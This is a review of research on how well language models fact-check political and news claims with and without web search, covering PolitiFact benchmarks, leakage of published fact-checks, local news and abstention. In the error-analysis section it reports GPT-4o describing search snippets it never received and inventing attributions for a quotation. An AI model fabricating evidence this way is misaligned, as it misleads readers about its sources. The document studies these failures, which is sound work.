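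Researchers try to keep existing fact-checks out of the search results by removing fact-checkers' websites, but other sites publish fact-checks too. In their main test, Quelle and Bovet removed PolitiFact's pages. When the agent checked Donald Trump's claim that the Obama administration had given Iran $400 million in ransom, its results still included a CNN page called "Fact-checking Trump tweets on Obama's payments to Iran".

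Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, also blocked any search result containing a word such as "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk". In their own example, one search result still gave a strong hint. A *New York Times* editorial claimed in June 2017 that a map from Sarah Palin's political action committee had incited the shooting of Gabby Giffords, a member of Congress. The result, from two months later, reported that the *Times* had issued a correction saying there was no such link.

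A date limit keeps such pages out. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, restricted Google to pages from before each claim. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, used a date limit, blocked fact-checking sites and rejected every page their program could not date. These rules also exclude useful pages that have no date, along with anything an official or expert said in response to the claim. They can also shrink the test, as in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, where Chen, He and Li (2026) had to drop 101 of 300 claims because they had no explicit date.

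Pages published after a claim was made can also mislead a model. In September 2014, the congressman Paul Ryan said that Miller Brewing and Anheuser-Busch were no longer US companies. PolitiFact rated this True because both had parent companies overseas. Quelle and Bovet's agent, which searched without a date limit, called the claim false. Its search results included a 2023 news story and a page about a 2016 deal that changed Miller's ownership.

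### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without PolitiFact's pages

In 2023 Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each of its six ratings, with and without the Google search agent described earlier. They scored the answers in two ways. Under the stricter method, an answer had to match the exact rating. Under the other, the top three ratings counted as "true" and the bottom three as "false", and an answer only had to fall in the right group. This table shows averages calculated from the paper's scores for each rating.

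| Model | Search | Right side | Exact rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 63.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 73.3% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4 | No | 75.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 78.2% | 34.4% |
| Random guessing | No | 50% | 16.7% |

Search helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4, which was already the more accurate model without it. Neither model came close to reproducing PolitiFact's exact ratings, and GPT-4 did slightly worse at this with search.

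The improvement came from claims with the top three ratings, where search raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.5% to 77.7% and GPT-3.5's from 42.5% to 62.2%. On claims with the bottom three, GPT-3.5 stayed at 84%, while GPT-4 fell from 82.9% to 78.6%. Search therefore mainly stopped the models from rejecting true claims, whereas in FacTool's test it had mainly helped them catch false ones. This may be because models without search tend to accept false claims in a chatbot's answers about history but reject true statements by politicians.

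Search did little to help the models rate misleading claims. With search, GPT-4's accuracy on Mostly False claims dropped from 68.7% to 55.8%, even when any of the bottom three ratings counted as correct. It gave the exact rating to 11.6% of Half True claims without search and 3.6% with it. GPT-3.5 with search never correctly rated a claim Half True. Search may have made Mostly False claims harder because an agent that finds a source for the accurate part of a claim might accept the whole claim.

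The paper also doesn't explain how "uncertain" answers, which the models were allowed to give, were scored. Each rating had 500 claims, so every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but many aren't, such as GPT-3.5's 92.19% on Pants on Fire claims. Some answers seem to be missing from the calculation. If those were the uncertain ones, the scores with and without search cover different claims. GPT-4's three-point gain is small enough that this could matter.

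Quelle and Bovet found no sudden drop in accuracy after September 2021, when the models' main training data ended. This is some evidence against memorisation, but they suggest that later training with human feedback may have added newer information. The claims they tested also ran only to 2022, and accuracy had been rising for years in all four conditions, which could hide a small drop. Both models were best at spotting Pants on Fire claims, so a growing share of these could also have raised the later scores.

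They also tested GPT-3.5 on fact-checked claims in 14 languages. For claims in their original language, search raised accuracy in 11 languages but F1 in only seven. In Spanish, accuracy rose from 51% to 75% while F1 fell from 50 to 46. Accuracy can rise while F1 falls if a model gives the most common verdict more often. With search, translating claims into English beforehand improved F1 in 10 of the 13 other languages.

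### Smaller gains for open models

Sahitaj and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 17,856 PolitiFact claims and four versions of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. They left out social media posts because nearly all of those were false, and merged the "Pants on Fire" rating into "False". The program used each claim as the search query and gave the model the top ten results. For 667 claims, no search results remained after they blocked the fact-checks.

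| Model | Macro F1, five ratings, no search | Macro F1, five ratings, search | Accuracy, true or false, no search | Accuracy, true or false, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 50.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 54.3% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 68.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.35 | 70.7% | 73.4% |

Search helped every model, but only by a few points. The 2.7-point gain for Llama 3.3 70B in the last two columns is close to GPT-4's gain in the earlier study. The smallest model gained the most in both true-or-false accuracy and the scores for its written explanations, and the table does not support Sahitaj and colleagues' statement that larger models benefited most from evidence. A better search might have found more, since the program never reworded a query or searched again.

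Fontana and colleagues tested open Llama and Mistral models on claims from several fact-checking organisations. They took 50 claims from each year from 2013 to 2023, half of them true, and 500 from 2024, of which only 30 were true. The model could answer from memory or make one search, on Google or Wikipedia. The paper's abstract reports no significant improvement from outside knowledge, while its results section reports that both sources improved the verdicts, most of all when the model received summaries of the pages. Search seems to have helped a little, if at all.

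All of these models were much worse at confirming true claims than at rejecting false ones. The lowest F1 for false claims was higher than the highest F1 for true ones. This is partly because only 6% of the claims in the 2024 sample were true, so labelling even a few false claims as true greatly lowers the F1 for true claims. The imbalance also makes it hard to tell whether the models did worse on true claims from 2024 because those claims were not in their training data.

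The best performer was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that Fontana and colleagues had trained on fact-checkers' verdicts. Its input was only the claim, with no evidence. Sahitaj and colleagues tested another small model, ModernBERT, which was right 64% of the time from the wording of a claim alone, compared with 50% for guessing. These models had learned what kinds of statement fact-checkers tend to rate false, and a large model without search may do some of the same. A score of 60% or 70% on true-or-false verdicts is therefore weak evidence of a model's factual knowledge.

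### Fifteen models with the fact-checks left in

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025; DeVerna and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information". The study did not block any pages.

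Without search, the standard models had macro F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.32, compared with about 0.16 for random guessing. GPT-4o chose the exact rating for 27% of the claims, while always answering "False" would have been right for 31%. Abstentions partly explain these results, because models got no credit for them.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did only slightly better than standard models. Those that improved on a comparable standard model gained 0.06 on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than its counterpart. OpenAI's o1 had the highest score without search, at 0.38.

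The researchers tested two ways of adding information. One was the search tool that OpenAI or Google supplied with the model. The other was a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which GPT-3.5 had written. For each claim, a program found the most similar summaries and put them in the prompt. These are the macro F1 scores with six summaries:

| Model | No help | Web search | PolitiFact summaries | Both |
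|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher with web search and GPT-4o mini 0.35 higher, far larger gains than in any of the studies above. OpenAI's search versions were separate, later models, so search may not explain the whole difference. Both Gemini models scored lower with search, but Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking in none. They may hardly have used the tool, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would have done with good search.

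The summaries helped every model, raising macro F1 by an average of 233% across all models and settings. That figure is so high partly because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o with search, which already scored 0.76, improved by 21%.

### How much of the gain is looking up the answer

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The right summary was among the six in the prompt for 98% of claims, so finding it and copying its verdict would have given about 98% accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86%. The scores in the summaries column therefore measure how well a model can find a published verdict in its prompt, and give very little indication of whether it could have reached that verdict from the evidence.

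Web search also let the models find existing fact-checks of the claims. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was judging in 46% of its answers, or 72% of those that included any link. GPT-4o mini did so in 44% of its answers. PolitiFact was the source the models cited most, and Snopes and FactCheck.org were also among the top ten.

GPT-4o with search gave the exact rating for 77% of the claims. Even if it was right every time it linked to PolitiFact's article, it would still have been right on about 57% of the rest, twice its accuracy without search. The linked articles therefore don't account for all of the improvement. But some of the other answers presumably drew on a fact-check without linking to it, so the contribution of independent evidence remains unknown.

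Comparing the studies gives another indication. The table shows how often each model gave the exact rating.

| Study | Model | PolitiFact's articles in the results? | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quelle and Bovet | GPT-3.5 | Removed | 25% | 28% |
| Quelle and Bovet | GPT-4 | Removed | 37% | 34% |
| Sahitaj and colleagues (five ratings) | Llama 3.3 70B | Removed | 36% | 41% |
| DeVerna and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Available | 27% | 61% |
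| DeVerna and colleagues | GPT-4o | Available | 27% | 77% |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Available | 32% | 29% |

Search changed accuracy by between minus two and plus five points when PolitiFact's articles were removed. When they were available, it added 34 and 50 points for the two models that clearly used it. The models and search tools also differed, so the table can't show that leakage caused the whole gap. But better search alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 50 points instead of a few, especially on ratings this fine-grained.

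### Is access to information the main obstacle?

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by a lack of the right information rather than by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the summaries included PolitiFact's conclusion as well as its evidence. A fairer test would give a model only the evidence.

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) created such a test, Politi-Fact-Only, in *Recon, Answer, Verify*. They collected PolitiFact's articles on 2,982 claims, spread evenly over five ratings. Three annotators spent about three months deleting the final rulings, comments that revealed the verdict, and information from after the claim. For instance, they cut the remark that an old picture "is being mischaracterized" from an article about a photograph of a car crash. This shortened the articles by 18% on average.

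Shukla and colleagues compared the full and cleaned articles using Llama 3.1 70B and three methods. The first prompts the model directly for a rating. The second, HiSS, splits a claim into parts and generates questions about each. The third, their own system RAV, generates and answers one simple question at a time. The scores are macro F1.

| Method | Full article | Cleaned article |
|---|---|---|
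| Direct request for a rating | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| HiSS | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| RAV | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The first two methods depended heavily on the verdict cues. RAV lost much less without them, partly because it had used them less. With the cleaned article and a direct request, Llama scored 0.32, about the same as the 0.31 it scored without evidence in Sahitaj and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the claims and prompts differed, but it suggests that access to information was not the only obstacle, since the cleaned article contained PolitiFact's evidence and should otherwise have helped far more.

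The annotators may have deleted real evidence as well as hints. PolitiFact's staff often interview experts after a claim appears, and a rule against later information would remove what they learned. However, on a sample of 200 claims, the annotators' ratings agreed substantially with one another and with PolitiFact's (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators probably worked from the cleaned articles, and if so, the remaining evidence was usually enough for people to reach the right rating.

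DeVerna and colleagues' results also show that access to summaries isn't enough for a weak model. Given the same six summaries, including the verdicts, the 3B version of Llama 3.2 scored 0.38, the 11B version 0.64 and the 90B version 0.84.

AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence gathered by people, provides better evidence for their view. Chen and colleagues report that systems reach between 54.2% and 72.8% accuracy on it with evidence they find themselves, and more than 81.6% with the human evidence. The gap probably overstates the problem, since the annotators picked their evidence to justify a verdict. But Chen and colleagues also showed that better searching helps. They turned the published fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions that an agent could consult as it worked. With these instructions, the accuracy of the DEFAME system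 rose from 70.8% to 74.8% on GPT-4o. It reached 74.2% on GPT-4o mini, higher than on GPT-4o without the instructions. Most of the gain came from using the instructions while searching for evidence, not when choosing the verdict.

Models can have trouble both finding evidence and interpreting it, and which problem matters more depends on the claim. A model may be able to reject an invented quotation once a search returns the right document. Choosing between Half True and Mostly False also takes judgement about what the speaker left out, and results with the cleaned articles suggest that models often lack that judgement.

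### When looking up an old verdict is the right thing to do

Quelle and Bovet argue that a model's memory of old fact-checks may be an advantage because misinformation recurs across platforms and languages. Someone who receives a ten-year-old hoax in a family chat needs the existing fact-check rather than a new investigation. DeVerna and colleagues' database suits this job well because it is fast and its owner controls its contents.

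However, the test made matching easy by searching for claims in the same words that PolitiFact had used. A hoax that has passed through several languages may be worded quite differently. A database of old verdicts also can't cover a claim that no one has checked. The model should then abstain, but DeVerna and colleagues found that models often gave a rating even when the matching summary was missing from the prompt. A model could wrongly apply the verdict on one claim to a similar one, such as a claim about unemployment in a different year.

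DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news and that performance there may be worse.

### The political lean of the sources

DeVerna and colleagues also examined which websites OpenAI's search models cited. They measured each site's political lean by who had shared it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The citations clustered around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own score, and still leaned left after the researchers removed PolitiFact. NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, rated nearly 99% of the cited sources generally credible, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center.

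DeVerna and colleagues are cautious about the cause. The models or their search tools may favour sites popular with Democrats, or the sites that publish reliable information on these claims may have more Democratic readers. The measure describes a site's audience, not the accuracy or slant of its articles. To find out whether the lean affects verdicts, researchers would have to compare the models' mistakes on claims by Democrats with those on similar claims by Republicans. Even if the verdicts were fair, Republican readers might trust a checker less if it mostly cited sites popular with Democrats.

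### What agreement with PolitiFact can show

PolitiFact's ratings are a reasonable standard for comparing a model with and without search, because the claims and ratings stay the same. A model that gives PolitiFact's rating has matched the judgement of experienced editors on a claim they thought worth checking. PolitiFact and Snopes rarely contradict each other, so a model that can separate PolitiFact's true claims from its false ones would probably also do well against another fact-checker's verdicts.

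The finer ratings are a less reliable measure of accuracy. PolitiFact rates a false claim Pants on Fire instead of False if it is also ridiculous, which is more a matter of judgment than of fact. With both search and summaries, GPT-4o gave the exact rating for 92% of claims, and about 60% of its errors were on Pants on Fire claims. It had probably rated most of those False, which would still tell a reader that the claim was untrue.

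A model can also match a fact-checker's rating through bad reasoning. In April 2016, Trump said that Ted Cruz was mathematically out of the race for the Republican presidential nomination. PolitiFact rated this Mostly True because Cruz needed at least 678 more delegates and only 674 remained to be won, although he might still have gained some uncommitted ones. Quelle and Bovet's agent also answered Mostly True, which the paper presents as a success. But the agent had reasoned that Cruz was not mathematically out because Trump had not yet reached the 1,237 delegates needed for the nomination, and it never worked out how many delegates Cruz could still win.

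On the payment to Iran, the agent found that the money was real and that people disputed whether it was a ransom, so it answered Half True. PolitiFact found much the same but gave more weight to experts who said it was not a ransom, and chose Mostly False. The score counts the agent's answer on Cruz as right and its answer on Iran as wrong, although its reasoning on Iran was closer to PolitiFact's.

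PolitiFact's choice of claims also limits what can be concluded from the results. Its editors look for statements that are significant and open to doubt, so a test on their archive can't show how often a program would wrongly flag the routine sentences that fill most news reports. It also can't show how well a program would do in the first hours after an event, before anyone has published a verdict.

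### Tests with newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons are now out of date, and few of the comparisons have been repeated with current ones. *Althea* found that ChatGPT with GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on all ten claims tested. Google's AI Mode missed one, and Perplexity and ordinary Google Search missed two each. Ten claims are too few to rank the tools. Fact-checks of the claims were also available online.

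*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a study of social media posts, included a larger test as a check on its method. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. GPT-5.4 identified 91% of the false and mostly false claims but only 66% of the true and mostly true ones, with a macro F1 of 0.73. Because 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, its overall accuracy was about 88%, slightly lower than if it had answered "false" every time. The study also chose the cut-off between true and false using the same claims, which tends to make results look better. The test measured agreement with PolitiFact and did not test search, but it shows that a 2026 model could still rate far too many true claims as misleading.

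For *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to decide when to search, open a page or stop. It averaged about 70% accuracy across six collections of claims, with fact-checking sites and later pages blocked. That average is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much search contributed.

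## Error studies on news reports, local events and fresh claims

A news report that a language model has just invented has no published fact-check for a search to find. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, used such reports to study where checking goes wrong. They had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write 92 reports from prompts that contained a mistake about the event, its time, its place or the people involved. Some of the stories were impossible, such as Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers years after his death. Others were unlikely, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, or nearly right, such as a report that dated the Sabalenka final a week early.

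Yao and colleagues then extracted 1,337 checkable claims by hand, added any missing names, dates and places, and searched the web themselves to find out which claims were true. The test therefore leaves out extraction errors. Each model received one claim at a time, with the date (1 August 2024) and a request to verify whether the claim was accurate or false. The researchers sorted the answers into five categories:

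- a right verdict with sound reasoning
- a right verdict with no reasoning
- a right verdict with wrong reasoning
- a wrong verdict
- no verdict

A model can reach the right verdict through wrong reasoning. One model correctly rejected an invented quotation in which Naomi Osaka celebrated winning the 2024 Australian Open. Its explanation didn't mention that she hadn't won, and based the verdict instead on the tournament taking place in January, which meant she would not be discussing a recent win in July.

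The models also judged whole reports, all of which contained false claims. GPT-4o accepted 9 of the 47 it had written but only 2 of GLM-4's 45. GLM-4 accepted 10 of its own and 8 of GPT-4o's. Models may accept their own writing too readily, but these counts are too small to show whether they do.

### More verdicts, right and wrong

GPT-4o checked the 697 claims from its own reports twice, once from memory and once with up to five Google results, using each claim as the search query.

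| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| None | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |
| Total | 165 | 165 | 532 | 532 |

With search, GPT-4o answered far more claims, but less reliably. Abstentions fell from 45% to 16% of all claims, and wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%. GPT-4o was right on 349 of the 382 claims it answered without search (91%) and on 493 of the 585 it answered with search (84%). Those right verdicts include some with wrong reasoning (5 without search, 11 with it). Excluding them, right verdicts rose from 49% to 69% of all claims.

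The whole gain from search came from false claims. On true claims, search led to fewer correct verdicts, more wrong ones and more abstentions. GPT-4o could already identify most of these claims as true without search, and poor search results seem to have overridden its correct judgments. Search also made its "true" verdicts much less reliable, cutting the share that were correct from 83% to 62%.

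Yao and colleagues conclude that models are better at verifying true claims than false ones. GPT-4o's results without search fit this conclusion, as it was right on 87% of the true claims and 39% of the false ones. But with search, it was right on 68% of the true claims and 72% of the false ones.

Since 76% of the claims were false, a program that always answered "false" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o with search, which was right on 71% (counting abstentions as errors). Unlike the prompt without search, the one with search asked for a verdict based on the snippets, and that wording may explain some of the drop in abstentions.

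### The price of a wrong verdict

Whether search helped depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. Suppose that a right verdict is worth one point, an abstention is worth nothing and a wrong verdict costs c points. The two settings are equally good when

349 − 33c = 493 − 92c

which gives c = 2.4. If a wrong verdict costs less than that, search is better. This could be true for someone sorting through rumours who will check the important ones by hand anyway. For a website that publishes its verdicts, wrongly calling a true report false could easily do more harm than two or three correct verdicts do good. Abstentions have a price too, because somebody has to deal with them. GPT-4o left 315 claims undecided without search and 112 with it.

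The balance changes again if most claims are true, as in an ordinary news report. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 90 of them true, and GPT-4o is as accurate on true and false claims as it was in this test. Without search, it would flag about four of the ten false claims and two of the true ones. With search, it would flag seven false claims and 13 true ones. Search would therefore catch about three more errors but give an editor 11 more false alarms.

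This calculation probably overstates how well the model does without search. GPT-4o already knew most of the true claims in the test, but it would not know those in a report on last night's council vote.

### Where the errors came from

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts reached with search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. Their example of irrelevant results is a claim that the pianist Bruce Liu had played Chopin's first concerto in a competition final. GPT-4o rejected it because his name appeared with the second concerto in a search snippet. Another claim concerned "the first shark attack" in an invented series of attacks off the coast of Maine. GPT-4o took this to mean the first in the state's history and cited an earlier death. Rewording the claim more carefully before the search would have prevented this mistake.

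Some of the reasoning errors were obvious. GPT-4o labelled the claim that Sabalenka was the second seed at the 2024 Australian Open false, then explained that she was ranked second and that seeding usually follows the rankings, and concluded that the claim was accurate. It gave its verdict before working through the evidence. Newer models that reason before they answer should make this mistake less often.

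Search returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. It was right on 64 of those (86%), about as often as when search returned results (84%). Yao and colleagues suggest that the lack of results led it to guess "false". Because so many claims in the test were false, guessing "false" would produce a high score without any evidence.

Some of these guesses came with invented support. In one case, the search found nothing, but GPT-4o rejected a quotation from the town manager of Watertown, Massachusetts, and attributed the words to the president of the town council. In another, it described snippets it had never received. *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, also reports made-up facts in models' explanations, including generic statements about breaking news. Rewording the claims as questions reduced the rate of fabrication, which fell to 14% for GPT-4o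 on claims that had previously caused errors.

A developer could also have the program withhold its verdict when a search finds nothing. In Yao and colleagues' test, that rule would have prevented 10 wrong verdicts but also 64 right ones, so it would not have been worthwhile by the formula above. With a more even mix of true and false claims, verdicts given without search results would probably be right less often, and the rule would be more useful.

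### Local and national news

Error rates were much higher for local news than for national and international news. On claims from its own reports, GPT-4o without search had an error rate of 39% for national and international stories (193 of 496 claims) and 80% for local ones (160 of 201). On claims from GLM-4's reports, GPT-4o's rates were 31% and 75%. GLM-4 also had a higher error rate on local stories.

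These rates count abstentions and wrong reasoning as errors, and 315 of GPT-4o's 353 errors on its own reports were abstentions. So the 80% is mostly cases where GPT-4o gave no verdict, which is sensible when the model can't look up a claim, such as one about a free rave in Watertown. Yao and colleagues don't break down the results with search by local and national news, so their test doesn't show whether search narrows the gap.

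They also report that models handle lasting facts ("Sabalenka is Belarusian") better than events, but the evidence is mixed. At its lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the lasting facts and 45% of the events. Lasting facts had a clear advantage only when the researchers allowed more randomness and took the majority verdict from five runs.

A small diagnostic study like this one is useful for finding kinds of failure, such as a model inventing evidence after an empty search, because people can read every wrong answer. It isn't a sound basis for estimating how often a newsroom should expect each failure. The 697 claims came from only 47 reports, each built around a mistake the researchers had chosen, and verdicts on claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together. The rise from 4 to 24 wrong verdicts on true claims is large enough to take seriously, but a handful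 of reports could account for much of it. The test also used a 2024 model and a single search per claim.

### Facts that changed after training

A newer model did much better on claims about recent changes. Walters, Chen and Toni (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company bosses, quarterly revenues and warnings on drug labels. They turned these facts into claims that gave either the current or the outdated information, so about half were true. One group of tests used GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. In the other tests, each model chose from the same ten search results. The table leaves out abstentions.

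| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own search | 55.7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fixed results | 54.6% | 89.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1% | 92.4% |
| gemma-4-31b | 45.7% | 77.2% |
| qwen3-8b | 58.4% | 85.4% |

Luna also gave 98 more verdicts with its own search than without it, so search increased both the number of answers and their accuracy. For GPT-4o, search had improved one and reduced the other. The models are two years apart, but the tests also differ. Without search, Luna's accuracy was close to chance, because its training data was out of date for every fact in the test. The correct information was also on Wikipedia or in an official record, which isn't true of much local news.

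The remaining errors often came from reading too little. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an old page on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss in March. Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches. Across all models with fixed results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

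Harder questions could explain part of that difference, so Walters and colleagues also put the right page in the prompt. gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt. For qwen3-8b, the number fell only from 16 to 8, so some models can accept outdated claims even with the correction in the prompt. This is a serious weakness for FacTool, which reads only snippets.

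### Questions about the latest news

Several tests use more recent events but ask questions instead of giving the model claims to judge. For *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) wrote questions from groups of news articles so that answering usually takes several searches. Their main test used 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. Accuracy with search ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, to 90% for GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's own search.

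| Model | No search | Researchers' search agent | Company's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% | Not tested |

Search helped every model a lot, but the software around the model mattered almost as much, so a newsroom can't assume that a good model comes with good search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered twice as many questions correctly with the researchers' agent as with Anthropic's search, while GPT-5.2 did better with OpenAI's search than with the researchers' agent.

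The limit on searches also affected the results. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking rose from 48.5% with a limit of one search to 80.5% with three, though Zhang and colleagues note that some open models did badly at the lowest limit because they broke the required format. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 67% when the limit rose from five searches to seven.

These scores measure how well a system finds answers that reporters have already published. The system never has to reject a false claim or decide that there is too little evidence, so a score of 90% doesn't show how many true claims the system would wrongly call false.

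Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbot models on each day's news for two weeks in February 2026. They used 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC articles in six languages. Accuracy ranged from 69% for GPT-4o mini to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash. On the American and Canadian questions, turning search off cut accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. In a one-day test without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower.

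About 71% of the chatbots' 1,497 errors occurred because they found nothing useful or relied on a source with different details. In Yao and colleagues' test, irrelevant or missing results also accounted for 71% of the wrong verdicts. The match is partly luck, since the categories differ and LLMs sorted the chatbots' errors, but both studies suggest that search is the main problem. The chatbots' outright search failures clustered around local details and little-known names, which is the best evidence here that local news remains difficult even with search.

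Suzgun and colleagues also added false details to questions about real events. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche but said that all nine missing people had been found dead, and its answer options included a description of the dead. Four models scored between 19% and 70% on these questions, compared with 88% to 96% on ordinary ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of cases. A model may therefore repeat a false claim that it could have rejected if asked about it directly.

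### New claims that fact-checkers had examined

Real rumours are harder to check than changed facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 901 claims that appeared in the last three months of 2025 and ran six models on them inside DEFAME, the system that plans its searches and writes a report. The first question was how many of the claims were really new to the models.

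The study had each model write a fact-check from memory and compared its evidence with that in the professional version. The models already had much of the evidence for 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model. For example, a story circulating in December 2025 about an English town that cancelled its fireworks for the sake of a walrus described an event from 2022. The claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028 was new, but a model could know from his birth year that he would be too young.

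All six models were 5 to 11 percentage points less accurate on the remaining claims, although for two of them the drop could be due to chance. Memory seems to help even when a model can search, perhaps by guiding the search. The familiar claims may also have been easier in other ways.

He and colleagues then kept only the 154 claims that passed as new for every model. On these, accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%, while always answering "refuted" would have scored 68%. Macro F1 ranged from 0.39 for GPT-4o mini to 0.56 for DeepSeek V3.2, with GPT-5.2 at 0.52. These results are weak for 2026 tests, but the selection left the hardest claims, and only 19 of them were true. DEFAME also reads just three pages per query, so the models might do better with other software.

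*VeriTaS* (2026), a collection of real claims updated quarterly, supports that suspicion. It reports that specialised fact-checking systems seemed to make the models inside them perform worse, and that errors were more common on claims from after a model's knowledge cutoff.

Fact-checkers had published a verdict on every claim in He and colleagues' collection before the test began, so the results provide little evidence of how accurately a rumour can be checked in its first hours.

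### When it is too early to tell

In those first hours, the right answer may be that nobody knows yet. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give that answer when they should. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, and human annotators checked them. Each model labelled every claim three times, with evidence cut off three days before the event, on the day itself and three days after. The correct label was "ambiguous" if the evidence available at that point couldn't settle the claim.

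| Model | Three days before | Same day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |

Llama 3.3 70B gave confident verdicts on events that hadn't happened yet. GPT-5.2 did this much less often, although no model beat always answering "ambiguous" on the earliest evidence. GPT-5.2's macro F1 at that stage was higher, however, at 0.64 against about 0.30 for always answering "ambiguous", which shows that it could also identify some claims that older evidence was enough to settle.

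Three more days of news only reduced the number of claims that the evidence couldn't settle from 1,598 to 1,489. This may be because the events came from Google's world news section, where coverage is fast and plentiful. A village council's decision could stay unclear for much longer. Xu and colleagues gave the models page titles, sources and dates instead of full articles, and the models didn't search for themselves, so the test is a better measure of caution than of fact-checking.

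### Languages and kinds of claim

The tradeoff between abstaining and making errors also appears in other languages when models work without search. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and asked for "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure must exclude those claims, so GPT-4o was right on only about 42% of all the claims and wrong on 15%. The small Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 10%, and was right on about 57% of all the claims and wrong on 32%.

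All five models did worse on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65% on claims worded as facts and 79% on those worded as opinions. Saju and colleagues suspect that models rely on cues such as tone and plausibility, which are less useful for a plain factual statement. By topic, GPT-3.5 made the most errors on the economy and the environment (37%) and fewer on health (22%).

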